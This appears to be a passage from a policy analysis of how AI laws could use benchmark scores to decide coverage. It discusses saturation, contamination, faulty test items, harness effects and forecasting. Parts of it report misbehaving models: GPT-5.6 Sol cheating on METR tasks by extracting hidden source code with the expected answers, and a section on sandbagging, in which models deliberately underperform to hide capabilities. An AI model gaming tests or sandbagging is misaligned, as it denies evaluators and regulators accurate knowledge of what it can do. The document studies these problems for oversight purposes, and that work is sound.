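For an equivalence clause, why scores rise together matters more than the number of components. Epoch AI suggests that models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or that developers may be improving many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. It considers the Claude pattern weak evidence for the second explanation. If the second explanation is right, an overall score is a good guide only to models whose developers tried to make them good at everything. A developer that trained a model mainly to find security flaws could produce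 a very dangerous model with a mediocre overall score.

A regulator could instead score each field separately. Burden and colleagues do this for a different purpose, to decide whether a model is general-purpose. They measure four areas of reasoning and compare ways of combining the scores. An ordinary average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, while a harmonic mean penalises weak areas more heavily. For the models they tested, the method of combining scores made little difference, and the pass mark mattered much more.

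A harmonic mean makes sense for measuring generality but is a poor choice for detecting models that are dangerous in only one field. A model that scores 5 in one field and 3 in three others has an average of 3.5 and a harmonic mean of 3.3, and neither figure shows the 5. To cover such a model, the law would have to apply to any model that matches the reference in at least one dangerous field.

### Safety benchmarks as a second trigger

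Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes a dual-trigger framework, which adds safety benchmarks to the capability score. These benchmarks test directly for harmful behaviour, for example by asking a model to help with a cyberattack. He argues that a model behind the frontier can still make such attacks easier, and that general benchmarks often don't measure this.

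The recommendation refers to a "combination" of high general capability and demonstrated harmful tendencies. If a model needed both to be covered, the safety tests could only narrow coverage, and dangerous specialized models without high general capability would be left out. Vanschoren's argument makes sense only if either one is enough for coverage.

He would keep costs down by testing in two tiers. All general-purpose models would get a cheap capability test and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a minimum capability, and any intended for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, would then get detailed tests for specific risks such as cyberattacks and weapons.

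The first tier partly defeats the purpose because it doesn't test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model built for biology would probably reach the second tier because of its intended use, but a general-purpose model that was mediocre overall and very good at designing pathogens would not. Adding a short test on each subject to the first tier would fix this at modest cost.

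Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are less mature than capability benchmarks. He cites a survey that lists 144 sets of safety tests, many of which cover very narrow problems. The best tests are for cybersecurity, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. On AILuminate, a set of tests covering 12 kinds of hazard, many models give unsafe answers more than 10% of the time.

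A model's abilities also differ from what it agrees to do. A model that knows how to make a pathogen but refuses to explain will appear safe on a test that counts harmful answers, so its developer could avoid the Act by training it to refuse. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model with high-impact capabilities, so letting them decide coverage here would be inconsistent. Tests for a second trigger would have to measure dangerous knowledge and skill with the refusals removed.

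The trigger might also require changing the law or the Commission's guidelines, because a dangerous but otherwise mediocre model would not qualify under their narrow interpretation of systemic risk.

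## What happens when benchmarks saturate, leak or contain errors?

A finding of similar performance is only as good as the tests behind it, and tests become less useful over time. A test is saturated when the best models all score near the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes the leaders from the models just behind them. Contamination happens when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data and raise its score without making it more capable. Some tests also have faulty questions or faulty marking programs, which can raise or lower a score.

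### When the leaders all score near the top

Saturation does the most harm to a law with a moving reference, such as the EU AI Act, because it is the leading models' scores that bunch together. OpenAI's launch page for a recent model, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares six models on GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions, and Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | GPQA-diamond | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
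|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 52.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 44.5% |

If the law treated any model within three points of the leader as a match, four of the other five models would match GPT-6 Astra on GPQA-diamond, but only Claude Fable 5.1 would on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The tests measure different skills, so their results don't have to agree. But a regulator that looked only at GPQA-diamond would see Gemini 3.8 Flash in second place and not know that it gets a third of Astra's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

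The loss of precision follows from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index. If a model's expected score is p, a small gain in capability raises the score in proportion to p × (1 − p), while the standard error is proportional only to the square root of that. The number of questions needed to separate two slightly different models is therefore proportional to

1 / (p × (1 − p))

Distinguishing between models that score about 96% takes about 6.5 times as many questions as distinguishing between models that score about 50%. At 96%, GPQA-diamond's 198 questions therefore separate models about as well as 30 would at 50%.

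Under the EU AI Act, a saturated test could hurt developers on both sides of the compute threshold. The Commission might designate a model below the threshold that is well behind the leaders because its score is nearly tied with theirs. A developer above the threshold would struggle to rebut the presumption with a test on which much weaker models trail by only two points. Models would also stay in the class for too long, because the leaders' scores could not rise any further. The four-test scale described earlier, for example, has a maximum score of 4.90.

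A fixed reference holds up better. GPT-4o scored 43.9% on GPQA-diamond, and the test still works well for models near that score. All six models in the table score more than twice as high, so a clause with GPT-4o as its reference would probably cover them all, but that's because they really are better. A fixed reference becomes a problem when the reference model scores close to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. If a law set its threshold at that score with no margin, it wouldn't cover a model that failed a single task.

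### Does the proposed saturation rule work?

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks every six months and phasing out saturated ones. They count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its maximum. The table applies this rule to five of the six benchmarks they propose. The 2025 scores come from Hobbhahn and colleagues and exclude the faulty Llama-2-7b run. The figure for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

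| Benchmark | Best three scores | Date | Third-best score's distance from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 81.3%, 79.2%, 77.5% | Early 2025 | 22.5 points |
| MATH-level-5 | 95.2%, 88.0%, 73.0% | Early 2025 | 27.0 points |
| HumanEval | 97.0%, 95.1%, 93.9% | Early 2025 | 6.1 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best score 80.9% | February 2026 | At least 19.1 points |
| GPQA-diamond | 96.0%, 95.3%, 94.6% | September 2026 | 5.4 points |

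On these figures, the rule would not remove any of the five. Newer models have almost certainly beaten the 2025 scores, but the regulator might have to run the tests itself to find out. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra include only one of the six tests, GPQA-diamond. The launch graphs for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, as listed in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, include none of them. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, now lists GPQA-diamond and MMLU-Pro as "legacy" tests on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

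The one-point rule is too strict. The paper that proposed it describes it as plausible that HumanEval had stopped separating the leading models by May 2025, although the third-best score in the paper's data was six points below the maximum. Faulty questions make the problem worse. If two of GPQA-diamond's 198 questions have the wrong answer on file, a model that answers every question correctly will lose 1.01 points and fall outside the one-point band, so the test could stay in use indefinitely.

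Hobbhahn and colleagues recognize this problem and would let the regulator lower the ceiling to allow for faulty questions. But to bring the third-best model within one point of GPQA-diamond's ceiling, the regulator would have to set that ceiling at 95.6% or less. GPT-6 Astra has already scored 96.0%, so the regulator would have to argue that Astra's answer to a faulty question was marked correct because of luck or memory.

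It would be simpler to retire a test when the gaps between the leading models are no larger than chance would produce. The first and third models on GPQA-diamond are 1.4 points apart, and the standard error of a 96% score on 198 questions is also 1.4 points, so this rule would retire GPQA-diamond. But the rule should apply only to laws with a moving reference. If the reference is fixed at GPT-4o, regulators can still use the test to tell whether a model matches it.

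### FrontierMath's fourteen months

Even very hard benchmarks may saturate quickly. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, and those in its hardest group, Tier 4, can each take a specialist several days. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro reached 13% later that year, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in 2026. In September 2026, about fourteen months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

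The first and last scores, 5% and 97.6%, come from different sets of problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 more. If models could not solve any of those 19 as first written, the highest possible score on the original set was 62%. Some of the later rise therefore came from fixing the problem set. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that from November 2025 Epoch AI also gave models ten times as much text to work with on each problem. Neither change comes close to explaining the rise.

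Epoch AI has declared Tier 4 saturated, but the one-point rule would keep it. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 share second place at 87.8%. Epoch AI scores models on the 41 problems it hasn't published, so each miss lowers a model's score by 2.4 points, and three models would need perfect scores before the rule applied.

### How answers get into training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, which contains test questions, their answers and discussions of both. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because each problem comes from a public software project in which a programmer had already fixed the bug, so the correct answer was online before the test existed. A distilled model could also learn test answers from its teacher's outputs, even if its developer never saw the test.

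Evaluators can detect contamination by prompting a model to reproduce benchmark material. For each problem in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach along the way. All three reproduced parts of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the wording of one problem and the exact fix, with line numbers, from little more than the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's later release notes. These results show that the models had been trained on some of the benchmark material, but not how much this raised their scores.

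To estimate the points, testers need questions that the model can't have seen. They can write a parallel test, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty, or use material that appeared after the model's training. OpenAI did the latter with ExploitBench because it was concerned that exposure to old software flaws had affected the results. It reports that on flaws from June to August 2026, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination may explain some of the drop, but the newer flaws may just be harder to exploit. Testers can check this by giving both versions to human experts, or to an older model trained before either set of flaws became public. If they do equally well on both, the new version isn't harder.

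Testers can also keep part of a benchmark secret from the start. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for much of it, while Epoch AI withholds the rest. In an early comparison reported in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems over two runs. Five of the eight were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen, compared with about three expected by chance.

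Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* repeated the comparison in 2026 with a model that solved many more problems.

| GPT-5.4 Pro | Solutions available to OpenAI | Held out by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the larger one is the opposite of what contamination would produce, since the model did better on problems that OpenAI had not seen. But the comparison is weak, because Tiers 1–3 have only 53 held-out problems, which gives the ten-point difference a standard error of about 7.5 points. It would usually fail to detect a real advantage of ten points, which is far larger than the two-point gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large on GPQA-diamond.

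### How contamination can bring a weak model under the law

GPT-4o mini scores 0.80 on the four-test scale, where GPT-4o's line is 0.99. Each correct answer on GPQA-diamond adds about 0.0165. If the training data of a model with the same scores as GPT-4o mini happened to contain the answers to twelve GPQA-diamond questions it would otherwise have got wrong, its score would rise to just above the line. A law that used the measured score would then cover the model, even though it was no better at science.

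The wording of the law affects whether a developer could object to the use of a contaminated score. California's SB 1047 clause compared models by their performance on benchmarks, and a contaminated score still counts as performance, although the developer could have argued that nobody would reasonably expect a leak. The EU AI Act refers to capabilities and treats benchmarks as a way of evaluating them, so a developer could argue that memorised answers aren't a capability. That argument would be strongest if the model scored much lower on a fresh parallel test. The same evidence would help a developer above the compute threshold whose inflated scores had undermined its rebuttal.

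Contamination can also exclude models that the law should cover. If the reference model was trained on the benchmark's answers, its score will be too high, and an equally capable model that wasn't trained on them will fall short. If both models were trained on the same questions, the effect partly cancels out, but a regulator can't assume that two companies' training data contained the same questions. It should therefore check the reference model for contamination before using its score as a threshold.

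### When the questions are wrong

OpenAI has audited two widely used coding benchmarks and advised against relying on either. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, was known to contain bad problems. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had each of 1,699 problems from the original reviewed by three engineers, and kept 500. In its 2026 audit, it re-examined the 138 of those 500 that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

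In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test required a particular function name, so correct solutions that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had requested. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 of the 500 problems. If models can't solve those legitimately, the highest achievable score is about 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would mean SWE-bench Verified was close to saturated even though that score was 19 points below 100%. A score well above 83.6% would be a reason to suspect contamination.

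OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

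If every broken task were impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. Models did score higher, so some of the faults must not have stopped them from passing. One fault even helps models: the tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Models may also have guessed or remembered requirements that the description left out.

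The FrontierMath benchmark also had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released a month later, changed 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI had already found in January that its marking program was rejecting a correct answer to one Tier 4 problem, which had lowered the scores of GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 by two points each.

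According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news digest, the correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. Errors therefore matter more for a law that uses a fixed score as its threshold than for one that compares two models on the same questions. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the original 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, or 38%. If it solved none of the seven problems that Epoch AI removed, the removal alone would raise its score to 44%. A law with a 40% threshold would then have covered the model in June but not in May. If the threshold were another model's score, the correction would have changed that score too.

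A law that sets a numerical threshold should therefore name the benchmark version and specify when corrections take effect. Otherwise a developer could suddenly be in breach because someone else fixed the scoring program.

### Hidden tests or public ones?

The obvious remedy for leaks is to keep test questions private. Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its Intelligence Index in October so that 60% of it now relies on private questions or answers. With the update, the best model's lead over the best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, grew from 3 points to 12, as one would expect if open models had benefited more from the tests being public. But the company also added two benchmarks and upgraded three others, so the gap may have grown because the new tasks suit closed models better.

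By contrast, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose selection criteria under which every question should be public if developers have to assess their own models, and access through an online service isn't enough. A test should be widely accepted, for example with more than 100 citations or regular use in companies' comparisons. It should measure general ability or add a skill that the other tests lack. It also shouldn't cost more than about $1,000 or take one engineer more than three days to run.

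These are sensible requirements for a fair test, but they favour older benchmarks. A benchmark needs time to gather 100 citations, and meanwhile its questions circulate and developers improve their scores on it. The top score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in less time than many academic papers take to be published. Hobbhahn and colleagues would give the body that selects the tests the final decision on which to accept, and it would need to use that discretion often to keep up with rising scores.

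Fixing any public test in law also makes its scores less informative, because developers then know exactly which questions count. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers can tune a system to a specified metric at the expense of what the metric stands for. The paper mainly covers standards that a product must pass. Under an equivalence clause, a high score brings duties, so a developer near the threshold may instead prefer to underperform.

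Hidden tests also have weaknesses. The regulator has to send the questions to the model, and if the developer hosts the model, the developer can see them. Epoch AI avoided this with DeepSeek-V3.2 by running it on another company's servers, which is possible only when the parameters are available. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench because its problems were public, but most of FrontierMath's were not, and its errors remained for over a year. A developer facing new legal duties could not check whether a bad question had pushed its model's score over the threshold.

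How much of a benchmark can be kept secret depends on who makes the decision. Under an alternative trigger like the one in SB 1047, developers need a test they can run themselves. When an official decides, as in a designation under the EU AI Act, the test can use hidden questions. The official can then show the developer any disputed questions, but those must be retired afterward.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could add hidden test sets to the public ones. One way to do this is to write a single pool of questions and divide it at random. Developers use the public half to check whether their models are near the threshold, and the regulator uses the hidden half to decide close cases. Random division makes the halves about equally hard, so a model that does much better on the public half has probably seen the answers. The difference between its two scores gives the regulator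 an estimate of how many points that added.

The drawback is that this takes many questions. For a model that scores around 50%, each half would need about 800 questions for a five-point gap to be twice its standard error. FrontierMath has 338 questions after two years of work by expert mathematicians. A regulator could commission 1,600 short exam questions, but not 1,600 research problems or large software tasks. It would also have to start on the next pool well before the first one stopped being useful.

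## How much does the result depend on who runs the test and how?

Whether a model matches a reference model can depend on the evaluator's elicitation and harness. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, budget and settings used to draw out a model's best performance. The harness is the software that presents the tasks to the model, gives it tools and records its answers. A law that names its benchmarks but not these conditions leaves some of the decision to whoever runs the test, often the developer, who may prefer a low score.

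### DeepSeek-R1 and the missing answers

Hobbhahn and colleagues ran a four-test trial in which GPT-4o's score of 0.99 was the threshold. DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66, third from the bottom of 33 models, while DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, scored 1.83. R1 is a reasoning model, and it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer.

R1 got 7.1% on GPQA-diamond, where random guessing among four options would earn about 25%. A regulator that looked only at the overall score, and not at the separate ones, would miss this sign of the fault. R1's 49.9% on MMLU-Pro is also below the 65% pass mark in the proposed screening, so its developer could have stopped after one test.

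A low output limit can stop a model before it finishes answering. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-diamond, and some companies that host it allow fewer. A regulator or court should discard a result produced under too low a limit, because an unfinished answer is no evidence of what the model knows. The regulator should rerun the test with a higher limit and require every report to state how many questions the model left unanswered. The test settings that Hobbhahn and colleagues list cover prompt style, the randomness of answers and the number of runs, but not the output limit, so a developer could follow them exactly and still cut answers off.

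### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports two sets of scores for the model on the same unpublished games. One set used the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model keep only its own written notes from one request to the next. The other used the Provider Adapter harness, where the model also keeps its private reasoning and the software condenses long conversations.

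| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. Sol would also have scored higher with the other features. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI switched them on, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

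A regulator deciding whether two models perform similarly should test both on the same harness. ARC Prize built its Standard harness for such comparisons. But a shared harness can still favour some models. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards this reasoning probably lowers their scores more than those of models trained without such access.

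The EU AI Act refers to capabilities, and 99.9% is the better evidence of what Astra can do because OpenAI uses both features in its own products. The regulator could test each model with the general features its developer offers to customers, then compare the best results. It shouldn't accept a harness that people have built for particular tasks. The Decoder reports that, with a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. If the regulator announced a harness in advance, a court should hold it to that choice, so that neither side can pick the score that suits it afterwards.

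### Smaller differences in the set-up

Smaller choices can also decide a close case. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests of one Claude model on the same tasks with different limits on computer resources. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, uses 60,000 attempts at coding tasks to measure how much single runs vary. The table shows results from both studies alongside several from Epoch AI.

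| What differed | Test | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and randomness setting | GPQA-diamond, gpt-oss | 74% to 80%, not statistically significant |
| Which single run counted | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 to 6.0 points |
| Limits on computer resources | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points |
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 | Up to 11 points |
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking | Up to 15 points |

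The margin of 0.20 used earlier amounts to about two points on every test, which is less than most of these differences. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of gaps below three points on coding tests for agents unless the set-ups match. Simple question-and-answer tests are less sensitive to prompts, so they are easier to standardise, but they leave out much of what agents can do.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

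METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than it had from any public model run on the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's horizon in three ways.

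| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None published |

METR considers none of these figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. If a clause used Mythos as the reference model, Sol's point estimate would fall below the threshold under METR's usual rule but could be far above it if cheating counted as success.

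A regulator shouldn't use the 270-hour figure, because finding the answer in hidden files doesn't show that a model can do the task. The 11.3-hour figure is easier to defend, but it assumes that Sol would have failed every task on which it cheated, and Sol might have solved some of them honestly. It is better to fix the flaws that made cheating possible and repeat those tasks. If that can't be done in time, the evidence is inconclusive and the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the leading models.

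Counting cheating as failure also gives a developer whose model scores near a legal threshold less reason to stop the cheating, because it keeps the score down. The ability to find and exploit flaws is itself a concern in cybersecurity, so a law about cyberattacks should test for it separately.

### When a low score pays

Developers usually want high scores. OpenAI put the 99.9% in its announcement of Astra, and its staff looked for the reason when Sol did badly on the same benchmark. Under a coverage test, they would have had no motive to look. If a law had set its threshold at 30% on the public games, OpenAI could have accepted Sol's 13.3% from the official harness and stayed outside the law without misreporting anything.

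Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways a developer might deliberately lower its model's score. It could make the model worse at the relevant tests, or run the tests in a way that gets less out of a capable model. A model can also conceal what it can do without the developer's involvement. Researchers call such concealment sandbagging.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators can detect models that deliberately perform below their ability. One team prepared five models, some of which did this on certain tests, and another team had to identify them. The evaluators classified one of the five correctly at first, and two after they were also allowed to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration brought every underperforming model back to full performance, but sometimes also raised the scores of honest models. The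 exercise involved few models and one team of evaluators, so it can't show how often detection would fail in general.

These results are less discouraging for an equivalence clause than they look, because the regulator only has to find out how well a model can perform, not prove that it was hiding anything. To keep the comparison fair, the regulator would have to give the reference model the same training, and for a closed model it would need the developer's cooperation.

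Statistics offer only limited help in detecting deliberate underperformance. Psychologists suspect faking when someone scores well below chance on a multiple-choice test, since avoiding the right answers requires knowing them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to do badly favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers, so this check could miss them. It could also wrongly flag DeepSeek-R1, whose score of 7.1% was far below chance because of a technical failure.

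Honest evaluators can also get misleadingly low scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that tests with a fixed computing budget can underestimate what agents can do, especially with newer models. According to The Decoder, success rates across seven benchmarks rose by up to 25% with larger budgets. A small budget could therefore make a new model look less capable than an older reference model that needs less computation to reach its best score.

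### Where the proposed safeguards are weak

Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to prescribe exactly how developers run each test. For agent tests they would require a command line, a Python tool and an editing tool. They argue that the harness needn't be the best available, because the regulator only needs to measure relative differences between models. But in Epoch AI's figures, a change of harness moved the scores of GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking by different amounts, so the choice of harness could change the gap between them.

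Prescribed budgets also go out of date. ARC Prize publishes its test software and settings and declares any tools it allows, which makes its policy a useful model for a regulator. But the policy caps each run at $10,000, and every Astra run in the table above cost more than $17,000. A non-profit can make an exception, but a regulator might have to amend its rules first. It is better to base time and hardware limits on what the tasks need. Terminal-Bench's maintainers ran version 4.0 with ample resources, then chose limits that don't affect the scores.

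The proposal would also ban developers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or to lower the score. The regulator would use statistical analysis and whistleblower reports to find violations, but it couldn't easily tell deliberate training from accidental contamination. The ban also wouldn't apply to a developer that weakens its model on a whole subject without using the test questions. If the weakness is lasting, the model really is less capable and there is less reason for the law to cover it, but if a little further training would restore the ability, the low score is misleading.

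Whistleblowers can report a deliberate plan to lower a score if they know about it and trust the law to protect them. They have much less to report if the developer simply never tried a better setting.

The strongest safeguard is a repeat test by the regulator. If the regulator gets substantially better results using the methods the developer claims to have used, the regulator's figure prevails. But this catches only developers that misdescribe their tests. A developer that openly used a weak method would pass, because the regulator has to use the same method. The rule should let the regulator choose any reasonable method and use it on both the developer's model and the reference model.

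Repeat tests also have practical limits. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that the most informative evaluations may be expensive. Anthropic notes that developers can reserve hardware for their tests but outside evaluators can't easily do so, which means a regulator may get a lower score for technical reasons. Access can also come with conditions. METR tested Sol under an agreement that required OpenAI's approval of its report, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

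Counting the higher of two results also makes a model more likely to be covered by chance. For a model exactly at the threshold, the chance of coverage would rise from about half with one run to about three-quarters with the higher of two independent runs. The word "substantially" in the proposal reduces this effect, but the regulator would have to specify how large a difference is substantial.

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect commercial reputation to discourage low scores, since customers may take them as a sign of a poor model. This works only for tests that customers still follow. A developer can also advertise a high score from its own harness and submit a lower one from the official harness, and both can be accurate, as Astra's results show.

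### Which version of the model counts?

Suppose a model scores ten points below the reference when its developer releases it. Six months later, another company builds a harness that raises its score to the reference level. People can now do more with the model, even though its parameters haven't changed.

The EU AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a user interface. Burden and colleagues argue that officials should consider those components when they judge how general a model is, but don't specify to what extent. An equivalence clause could reasonably count general tools, such as the ability to run code, and exclude strategies that people wrote for the test. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a separate experiment, the model wrote its own maze solver for one game. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance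 of the model and its tools, but there is a good case for counting the maze solver because the model devised the strategy itself.

A better harness may raise the reference model's score too. If the regulator compared new results with an old recorded score, older models would seem to catch up when only the harness had improved. The regulator should therefore retest both the older model and the reference model under the new conditions, which is another reason to keep the reference model available. If the older model now matches the reference model, its developer's duties should start when the regulator informs the developer, because the developer may have had no way of foreseeing the other company's work.

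The answering budget needs a limit as well. A model that matches the reference only with ten times the budget may be just as useful to a well-funded attacker, but few ordinary users would run it that way. The regulator could test both models at several budgets, up to the largest that their developers offer to customers, and state in advance which budget will determine whether the clause covers a model.

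Later fine-tuning is easier to regulate when the original developer does it, because the regulator can require new tests with each major update, than when outsiders modify a model that anyone can download. Taylor and colleagues raised some honest models' scores with one demonstration, so there is no sharp boundary between drawing out an ability and adding one. Cost could be a rough guide. If anyone could get the improvement for a few dollars, it makes sense to attribute it to the original model. If it took weeks of expensive training, the company that did the training should be responsible for the result.

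## Can a developer know before training that its model will be covered?

A developer can calculate before training whether its model will cross a compute threshold, but it can't measure the model's performance until the model exists. If a benchmark-equivalence clause imposes duties before or during training, the developer has to forecast the model's test scores. The best published forecasting methods are accurate to within a few points under good conditions, but even an error that small can make the forecast wrong about whether the model will match the reference.

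Some duties do little good if they start late. A thief can copy a half-trained model, and employees can use a finished one for months before its release. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, therefore treats a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a model above the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators can use a metric as a first filter only if it is easy to measure early, which for now rules out capability tests.

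### Forecasting from smaller models

To forecast a score, a developer usually trains several small models with the same recipe, tests them and extends the trend. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted this curve:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Here Q is the share of correct answers, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose a developer's models score 40% with 10^23 operations and 60% with 10^24. Then −ln Q falls from 0.92 to 0.51, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 0.56. Another tenfold increase, to 10^25 operations, brings it to about 0.28, which gives a forecast score of 75%.

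Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The error averaged 2.0 points over 12 benchmarks but reached 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The conditions were good for forecasting, because the data and the ratio of data to parameters stayed the same and the team left out small models that scored close to chance.

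When small models score near zero, their scores show no trend to extend to larger models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the models part of a worked solution. Scores rise smoothly with the amount of help, so one curve can describe the effect of both help and scale. Setting the help to zero then gives the forecast. On GSM8K and two harder tests, this reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. One conventional forecast was close to 100% for a model that scored 12%. The method needs a correct worked solution to every problem, and the paper does not test it on agent tasks.

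Forecasts also get worse as the gap in compute between the small models and the target model grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, forecasts were useful only when the small models had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. A developer planning a run of 10^25 operations would therefore need a model trained with about 10^23, which costs around $100,000 at the rough price used earlier. But many tasks have no regular trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. Some tasks also scaled predictably in one research group's experiments but not in another's.

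Once training has begun, the developer can use the unfinished model's benchmark scores to predict its later ones. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a small network to do this, with an average error of 2.0 points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for conventional curves. Such predictions could help with duties that start partway through training.

### Forecasting the leaders too

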